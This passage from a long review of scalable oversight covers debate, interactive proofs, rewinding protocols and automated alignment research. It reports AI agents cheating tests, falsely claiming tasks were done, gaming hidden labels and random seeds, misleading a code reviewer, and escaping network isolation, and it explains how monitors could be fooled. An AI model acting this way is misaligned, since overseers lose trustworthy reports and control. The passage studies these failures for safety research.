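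Both good and bad conduct carried over to new tasks. Shen tested models trained on the resource tasks in workflows where the requirements for releasing a product changed partway through. Both models did all the work, but the one trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of the tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. Because both models were trained, part of this difference may be harm from the training that the penalty prevented. In another test, penalties for false software reports reduced profitable violations of resource limits from 45.2% to 27.4%.

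There is less evidence that bad conduct carries over. On 25 tasks from an outside benchmark, 32% of the original model's attempts were flagged as hacks, compared with 68% for a model trained only on the software reports without a penalty. Shen presents these results as illustrations, not as an estimate for the whole benchmark. Shen also cites studies in which reinforcement learning in production training environments caused misalignment, so the concern isn't limited to simulated offices.

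The penalty worked in a setting where a program recorded every violation exactly. This result is strong evidence that developers can train a small model to respect rules they can write down and monitor. A supervisor who wants a model to be honest about the weaknesses of a research plan has no such record. If she penalizes only the dishonesty she notices, she may also reward dishonesty she misses.

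### When honest work cannot pass

Impossible tasks are an especially clear test of conduct. If no correct program can pass a set of tests, every pass is a false positive, and the honest response is to report the problem. A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail scores that report 0, the same as a failed attempt, so training against it on these tasks rewards only cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' own reports, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29%. We can't tell from these figures which model was more honest, because they measure different behavior. We also can't tell how much of the behavior came from training against checkers, because there are no matching figures for the base models. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behavior seems to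 get worse as tasks get harder, and treat impossible tasks as the extreme case.

Shen also cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents looking for solutions to their tasks escaped network isolation and got into other organizations' systems.

### Measuring transfer when nobody can grade the result

In all the experiments that detected transfer, researchers could score the new task. Yin and colleagues used a judge to compare conversations, and Shen used a program that recorded violations. Without such a score, researchers couldn't tell whether the training had transferred. Two models might have the same results in mathematics, programming and law, while one writes sound research plans and the other writes plans with flaws that no reviewer recognizes.

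Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem using a true task and a training proxy, which is a similar task that is easier to train on. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at predicting those results, but if the tests don't measure honesty well, it has learned to predict the wrong thing. To check whether the skill carried over, supervisors would need a way to judge the experiment the model designs, which they lacked from the start.

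They think researchers could either learn enough about generalization to predict it without grading the true task, or find better ways to grade that task. To develop either approach, they suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and hiding the experts' verdicts until the end. This would show whether a method helps people who know less than the system they supervise. Researchers would still have to assume that methods that work on tasks only experts can judge will also work on tasks no one can judge.

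The existing measurements give little support for that assumption. Hu and colleagues' 18 models ranged from a 28-point loss to a 24-point gain outside the fields they had trained on. If results vary that much on tests with known answers, an average across those tests is a poor predictor of performance on a task where nobody knows the answer.

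## Whether a hard judgement can be broken into exact checks

A supervisor may be able to check small pieces of an answer even if nobody can grade the whole. This is the optimists' fifth premise, and it has much better theory behind it than the hope that ability and conduct carry over. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can catch a far more powerful generator in a false claim by asking questions the generator can't predict. They call the generator a prover because it has to convince the verifier.

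### Freivalds' check

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. To test the claim without multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match.

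With r = (1, 1), the first calculation gives (41, 93) and the second gives (41, 94), so she catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), because the zero cancels the column that contains the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error, so the chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

The same bound holds for a wrong matrix of any size. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero entry d. With the rest of r fixed, switching the entry that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by d, so at most one of the two settings can make the total zero and hide the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing AB by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take 60 million.

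The leaky checkers in earlier experiments accepted the same wrong answers every time, so training could make those answers common. No wrong answer passes Freivalds' check every time, provided that the verifier picks r after the prover has committed to C. A prover that knew r in advance could choose a wrong C that would pass.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof extends this idea to a conversation. It must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

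Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a fast verifier, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include checking claims that something doesn't exist, for which there may be no short witness.

A small example shows the main technique. Suppose a prover claims that two settings of the switches x and y have x on and y off, when only one does. Using 1 for on and 0 for off, the verifier writes the condition as g(x, y) = x(1 − y), which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.

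1. The verifier asks for a formula in x for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support its claim of 2, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 10, but the true sum is 5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover is very unlikely to escape here by luck.
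3. She asks for a formula in y for g(5, y). The true one is 5 − 5y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover needs them to add up to 10, so it sends another false formula, such as the constant 5.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3, and calculates g(5, 3) herself. It is −10, but the prover's formula gives 5, so she rejects the claim.

With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings to count, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. (The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that she can choose at random from a finite range.)

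The last step only works if the verifier has a formula for g. The formula gives a value at 5 even though a switch has no such setting. If g were a person's opinion of a contract, the verifier would have no formula to evaluate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results need a mathematically defined computation. They don't carry over when the computation consults an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, such as human judgement or the web.

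### Debate between two provers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this in 2018, in the paper that introduced debate. Suppose two models carry out the same million-step procedure, in which some steps call for a human judgement, and they report different final results. Each then reports its result after step 500,000. If those results match, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. After 20 halvings the dispute is about a single step. The judge has to check only that step, and if it calls for a human judgement, she can make it herself.

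As Chen and colleagues recount, Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, even with an oracle. But their proof allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later introduced doubly efficient debate, summarized in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponentially more.

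Both versions need one of the models to argue for the truth. If the two models share a mistake, neither will dispute it, so the judge will never see it. Chen and colleagues add that the models need equal abilities and a reason to oppose each other. Irving and his co-authors acknowledge that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving works because each model can output its exact state at step 500,000. An argument in ordinary language may not have a midpoint that the two sides can compare. In 2020, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

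Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to name the false step, it has a 1% chance of guessing right. The judge could reject any argument this complicated, but then she would also reject sound ones. This case is worse than the ones Paul Christiano discussed with John Wentworth, where someone could point to the flaw.

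Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability but doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then argues that one of the estimates is too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion then has a probability of only 37%, and a prover that can't locate the flaw will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

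An honest prover with a long chain of reasoning would face the same difficulty, so the method requires stable arguments, in which small changes to the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. The chain of 100 steps is unstable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the estimate for the conclusion from 37% to 90%. An argument for a piece of code can be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, since no single test matters much.

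An honest prover that has a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one that uses an obfuscated argument, with about the same computational effort. The prover needs to find only one stable argument, but some true claims may have none that anyone can find. The theorem doesn't show how common such claims are.

### One prover and a sample of human judgements

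Two protocols from 2026 do without the truthful debater. Neither can work for every computation that uses an oracle, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, a verifier who skips any of them may miss an error that changes the result. Both protocols therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to some fraction ε of the human answers change.

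In the most efficient of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations, the exchange has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole procedure and records every question for the human and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, with an existing cryptographic protocol, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
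4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and a person checks the answers.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false too. If ε is 1% and the person checks 200 answers, the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, whether the record contains 10,000 answers or 10 million.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which a supervisor can do to an AI model but not to a person. She saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This is similar to questioning many suspects in separate rooms.

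| | Single prover with cryptography | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a false claim in one run | At most 1/2 | At most 1/3 |
| Provers covered | Those with limited computing power | All, including those with unlimited computing power |
| Human answers checked | 2/ε | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Verifier's other work | Grows with the input's length and 1/ε | Grows with the lengths of input and output and 1/ε, after reading the procedure once |
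| Prover's work | Polynomial in the size of the procedure | Roughly proportional to the size of the procedure |
| Assumptions | Robustness and secure cryptography | Robustness and no memory outside the saved state |

Repetition reduces the errors, as it does in Freivalds' check. Thirteen runs of the rewinding protocol bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that covers provers with unlimited computing power, but its verifier does more work as the procedure grows. Another of their protocols needs only one query and no robustness if the oracle follows a simple enough algebraic formula.

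The rewinding guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the supervisor doesn't restore. A developer can prevent this for a model that only produces text, but doing so is much harder for an agent with network access, as shown by the agents that escaped network isolation in July 2026.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that identified the digit from six pixels with 59.4% accuracy. The procedure ran the classifier on up to 67 million random sets of pixels and took a majority vote. The verifier needed only about 76 of those outputs to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. In the largest case, the verifier took an eighth as long as running the procedure, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running it.

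The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not yet that it is useful. Guan and colleagues chose images with robust votes, where about 30% of the answers would have had to change to reverse the result. With ε at 1%, the same confidence would take about 2,800 human answers. They point out that for a simple vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many answers herself, without a prover.

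### What robustness rules out

Chen and colleagues' first example is a long legal contract in which a person has to judge every passage. Suppose it has 10,000 passages and a single bad one makes it unacceptable. Changing one answer then reverses the verdict, so the procedure isn't robust at 1%. Checking 200 random passages would find the bad one only 2% of the time. If ε were small enough to cover this case, the protocol would need more than 20,000 checks, which is more work than reading the contract.

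They suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That wouldn't help here, because with three people per passage, two changed answers out of 30,000 would still reverse the verdict. Asking more people also wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share, like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

These protocols are therefore best suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. The stability requirement in prover–estimator debate also favors such conclusions. Wentworth worried mainly about the opposite case, in which people's survival depends on one property that is hard to check.

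The honest prover also has to know what the human would answer. In the theorems, it can consult the same oracle as the verifier, but in practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, since collecting them would defeat the purpose. If an honest model predicted each answer correctly 99% of the time, it would pass all 200 checks only 13% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some wrong answers, and would then need more checks to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one.

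Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in their closing list of open problems. Their verifier is too weak to carry out the computation, but she must have a description of it. They leave open whether any such protocol could work for a task that nobody knows how to do. For the contract, the description is "ask about every passage and accept the contract if all are sound." Nobody has a comparable description for deciding whether a new kind of AI system is safe to release, so a supervisor would have to invent one before she could use either protocol.

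### Training a prover to be checkable

In these protocols, the verifier's random checks make up for her weakness. A developer can also try to train a model to write answers that a weak verifier can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Leike's third experiment at OpenAI, which took this approach with school mathematics problems.

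A single larger model wrote both the helpful solutions and the "sneaky" ones meant to fool the small verifier. In each new round, the verifier trained partly on the earlier sneaky solutions.

The verifiers became harder to fool. A verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every test attack after the first round. With a thousandth, some attacks still worked until the fourth round, and with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed the problems at both extremes. But if the instability with the smallest verifier holds up, it is bad news for supervisors who fall very far behind the systems they supervise.

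Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in making solutions readable a "legibility tax". A model might avoid it by reasoning however it likes and then writing a separate proof for the reader. The sneaky solutions also became subtler over the rounds, and people got worse at spotting their errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game depended on an answer key to determine whether each solution was correct, and Kirchner and colleagues leave tasks without a key to future work.

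### Debates before people and weaker models

The theorems about debate assume a judge who gets the last small step right. The evidence on whether real judges do is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

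People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single model argued for one of the statements (consultancy), accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate result is encouraging because it shows mistaken beliefs being corrected, but guessing would score 50%. If the group had 92 people, as the percentages suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the final score would run from about 47% to 68%, so the data don't establish that people were better than chance after the debate. A judge who was 57.6% accurate on both true and false claims would have a Youden index of only 0.15.

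Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. They describe this as transfer, but their own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily explain the increase. Combining several people's weighted votes produced the best result, 65.3%.

Among the weaker models that served as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant. In panels of similar models, a judge that alone started with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a judge that alone started with a wrong one.

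Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for mixed results like these. They used programming and logic problems with known answers, so they could check every verdict. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. In the main comparison, adding the critic raised that score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models. It made no clear difference in the other two.

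The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critic. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, which reduced that error by 7 to 10 points. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present this one as a hypothesis.

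They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that letting the two sides answer each other added nothing. The theory relies on many rounds of narrowing a dispute, so these experiments support model-written criticism more than they support the recursive part of debate. Repeated exchanges may still help in training, which the experiments did not test.

Carro and colleagues cite two other studies of debate training from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. In the other, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge's accuracy with untrained debaters may therefore overstate the judge's accuracy with debaters trained to win.

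A judge may also reach the correct verdict despite getting a check wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of oversight record whether the judge rejected a bad solution, not whether she found the error. They collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields, with experts' notes on what is wrong in each. One set contains arguments that correctly conclude a program is faulty but give the wrong reason. A judge who accepts such an argument would be marked correct in most experiments, but she may be unable to recognize the next faulty program.

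### Safety properties that people can specify

If people could write a safety property as an exact condition, a proof checker could verify it without a debate. They have done this for some properties of ordinary software. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. Later proofs covered properties such as keeping one program's data from another. For AI systems, people can write conditions on outputs and actions:

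| What people want | A condition precise enough to check | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps secrets | One program's outputs never depend on another's private data | Leaks through timing, if the mathematical model of the machine ignores time |
| An image classifier that is hard to fool | No change of up to 1% in each pixel alters the label | Larger changes, and whether the label was right in the first place |
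| An agent that respects its limits | The agent never makes more than a set number of requests | Other ways of causing the harm that the limit was meant to prevent |

Checking such a condition is different from proving that a system will always meet it. A program can count an agent's requests, as in Shen's experiments, and can block any that exceed the limit. This guarantees that the limit holds, even if nobody understands the agent. Proving things about a neural network itself is much harder, and the methods that work on small networks don't scale well to large ones.

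Nobody has a comparably accepted condition for honesty, manipulation or keeping humans in control. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of deception, but these typically refer to what a system believes and intends, so a supervisor would need a reliable way to read off a language model's beliefs to apply them. A proof that a plan harms nobody relies on a description of the world in which the plan will unfold, and it holds only as far as that description is accurate. Engineers can write good equations for a power grid, but nobody can do so for a country's politics.

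Formal specification is therefore most useful for limiting what a system can do, whatever its motives. Supervisors would still have to judge the work the system does within those limits.

### What stays fuzzy

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. Suppose one law requires "reasonable notice" before a price increase. A program can confirm the date of each letter announcing the increase and compare the recipients with the customer list. A person can read a sample of the letters and say whether they are clear. No program can decide whether the notice was reasonable, but these checks leave a judge with a much smaller question.

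Someone still had to choose the parts to check. If the list leaves out the fact that half the customers don't read the language of the letter, every check can pass and the conclusion can still be wrong, just as a proof can be correct when the statement it proves was mistranslated. A debater could point out the omission, but only if it noticed the problem and had a reason to mention it.

The verifier also has to combine the answers into a verdict. Six days may be too short, or it may be enough if the letter was very clear, and the law may not specify how to weigh the time against the clarity. Any rule for combining the answers fixes that weighting in advance, so the verifier's procedure already contains the fuzzy judgement.

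A person's answers to even the small questions depend on how they are asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an exchange can verify the right claim while steering how the judge interprets the evidence. A prover could report that 97% of customers had the letter within a week, or that 3,000 households learned of the increase from their bill. Both could be true of the same mailing, but a person might call the notice reasonable after hearing the first and not after hearing the second. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier questions, and a person who has just heard one side's account doesn't fit that definition.

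## Alignment research as the test case

The sixth premise of the optimistic argument is that people can supervise enough research done by AI to make still more capable systems safe. If that holds, people only need to supervise AI researchers about as good as the best human ones. Those AI researchers can then help with the next step, so people don't have to work out alone how to supervise a vastly superhuman system.

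The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for a system that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and probably much easier. He also thinks that if AI systems accelerate the development of their successors while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time.

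People who hold the three views disagree about the plan because alignment research mixes work that a program can score with judgements that nobody can check. Leike and Wentworth disagree about whether people could judge the results. Someone who thinks even exact checkers are fragile would add that the agents will also exploit the scores.

### How much of the research people can check

In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plan, Paul Christiano compared fields by how much easier it is to evaluate an answer than to produce one. He thought evaluation was far easier in mathematics but not much easier in fields that depend on complicated judgements. He placed alignment "somewhere in the middle", with different strands of the research at different points between the two.

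Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy in fields where people have found robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano answered that people can recognize a good definition much more easily than they can come up with one.

Even if that is true, a lot of work may have to come first. Another participant cited AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took about a tenth of the effort spent learning which attacks a good cipher has to withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Alignment researchers may similarly have to spend years learning what to check for before checking becomes the easy part.

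Leike himself thought it unlikely that people without AI assistance could avoid accepting any bad proposals.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with further experiments or formal methods. He is fairly optimistic about automating both, because people have a good record of evaluating science. His main concern is conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or developing an overall safety strategy. People can evaluate this only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a weak record in comparable fields such as philosophy and futurism.

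Some researchers want more alignment research to aim at measurable targets. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes this for auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Researchers can accept his objection and still use a good score where one exists, but they may need a new concept before they know what to score.

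### Agents with a number to improve

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a research problem with a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents had to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak model's labels. The models had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

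The agents never saw the labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Results on new kinds of data are better evidence than the test scores. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

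A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system gained half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that the agents' ideas exploit features of the particular data and models the agents work with.

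The agents also gamed the experiment in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label.
- Agents tried many random seeds (the settings that determine chance variation in training) and kept the luckiest.

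When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside for testing, so a held-out test built from similar data would not have caught them.

Leike gets direct support from Wen and colleagues, who report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But they also had correct labels to score the methods against. They expect harder-to-verify ideas to appear if developers optimize only for results.

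### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of targets. The ten failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure, and the score for each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

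$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The agents maximized the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability were disqualified automatically, and a second model read the agents' code to enforce the rules.

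For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested selected methods with Petri, an auditing tool that stages conversations to provoke misbehavior. These methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

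For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods have random errors in their scores, the highest score will on average be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

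The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count includes only cheating the monitor noticed, and the researchers acknowledge that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

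A smaller trial is closer to the problem of overseeing superhuman systems because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been optimizing audit scores, and the gap in capability between the two models was small.

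The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claims that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers instead to evaluations specified in advance, which is better wording because people chose the benchmarks and a language model scores some of them. The paper also warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and says that nobody tested whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

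### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

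The agents did all the engineering and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned the hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer said that one agent had tried a few signals inside a model, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

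AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a generator–verifier gap, since the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But they note that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper. A reviewer that rejects everything has a Youden index of zero and is useless for training.

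The same model did the research in both cases, so the contrast with Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results suggests that a clear score matters a great deal. But the tasks, tools and number of scored attempts also differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, although a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

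These agents did not hide or misrepresent their experiments, as far as the researchers could tell. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. That is good news about their conduct, but it also shows that honest research can reach conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.

### How a safety assessment could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail catastrophically even if the agents don't sabotage the work, because honest research can be mistaken. In their version of the plan, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

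Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful system is scheming, and developers can't safely give it a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the powerful system. A benchmark like those Chen, Wen and Kirchner used can show whether a score rose, but not how much that score reveals about the powerful system.

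Training adds to the difficulty if it rewards research that reviewers approve of. Suppose a model's studies contain 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, so they catch 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 of the 28 remaining errors and miss about 19. The research has improved, but reviewers catch only 33% of its errors, down from 74%, and the drop in errors they find makes the work look better than it is. The number of undetected errors would rise only if training made subtle errors more common, as it can when a checker accepts the same mistake on many problems.

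Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model being tested can see the file name.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment research, an overly favorable assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is strongest for failures that appear only once a system is able to cause great harm. Less capable systems do provide feedback, as when agents broke out of network isolation in July 2026. But if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to succeed, that feedback would be reassuring until the system was capable of great harm.

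### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that before any research there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Researchers run ten studies to look for signs of it. If the model isn't scheming, every study finds nothing. If it is, each study has a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss a scheming model is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten studies that find nothing reduce the probability of scheming from 20% to 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,100.

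Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well in every test. The chance of ten clean results from a scheming model is then

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

and the probability of scheming after ten clean results is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.101}{0.2 \times 0.101 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 2.5\%$$

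This is about a hundred times higher than the estimate that treated the studies as independent.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ten clean, independent studies | 0.024% |
| Ten clean studies, 10% doubt about a shared assumption | 2.5% |
| One hundred clean studies, same doubt | 2.4% |
| Ten clean studies, doubt reduced to 1% | 0.27% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would make almost no difference to the risk, but one good test of the assumption could reduce it by a factor of nine. Automation makes these studies much easier to run, but it may not help as much with testing the assumption.

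The checking protocols based on random samples wouldn't catch this problem either. Anyone who examined one of the ten studies would find its results correct. The error is in how someone combined them, and the correct way to combine them depends on a doubt that may not have occurred to anyone. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain evidence of this kind. They mention one technique from safety engineering that maps the dependencies between pieces of evidence and can represent the shared assumptions people know about.

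### Whether human research is any better

One could reply that human researchers also make undetected errors, share assumptions and want reviewers to approve of their work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so their case against automation depends on showing that AI research would be worse.

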